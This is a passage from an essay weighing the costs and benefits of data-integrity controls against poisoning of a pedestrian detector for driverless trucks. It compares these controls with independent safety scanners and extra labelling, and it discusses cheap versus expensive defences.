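Once a supplier has these basic controls, further spending on data integrity competes for money with measures that protect people more directly. In the earlier example, an independent laser scanner reduced the expected injuries from a poisoned detector from 25 a year to 0.025, a factor of 1,000. A control that stops 80% of attacks reduces expected injuries by a factor of five. The scanner also protects people when the detector fails because of a faulty labelling rule, a dirty lens or a scene missing from the training data. Equipping a whole fleet with scanners costs more than €50,000, but driverless trucks commonly carry certified ones already.

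The same €50,000 would pay for labels on another 200,000 images, perhaps of people kneeling, sitting or half hidden behind pallets. Every detector has accidental weaknesses of this kind, while there is no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a safety-critical industrial model.

Stricter controls can make the data worse. If correcting a label requires two approvals and a new signature, engineers will correct fewer wrong labels. Filters that delete suspicious images may remove the rare scenes that matter most for training the detector. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns more generally that properties that protect a system from attack can conflict with those functional safety requires.

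A determined attacker can also bypass a well-protected dataset by tampering with the training code, the downloaded network or the finished model file. Improving a control so that it stops 95% of data attacks instead of 80% achieves little if the attacker can replace the model file that the supplier sends to its trucks.

These objections are much weaker against cheap controls such as hashes, access limits and random allocation, most of which would catch or contain some ordinary mistake within a year or two. The supplier should be more sceptical of expensive measures that only an attack could justify, such as robust training or a forensic inspection of every image. Those make sense if the component has no independent way to fail safely, or if the supplier has a specific reason to think that someone wants to corrupt it.
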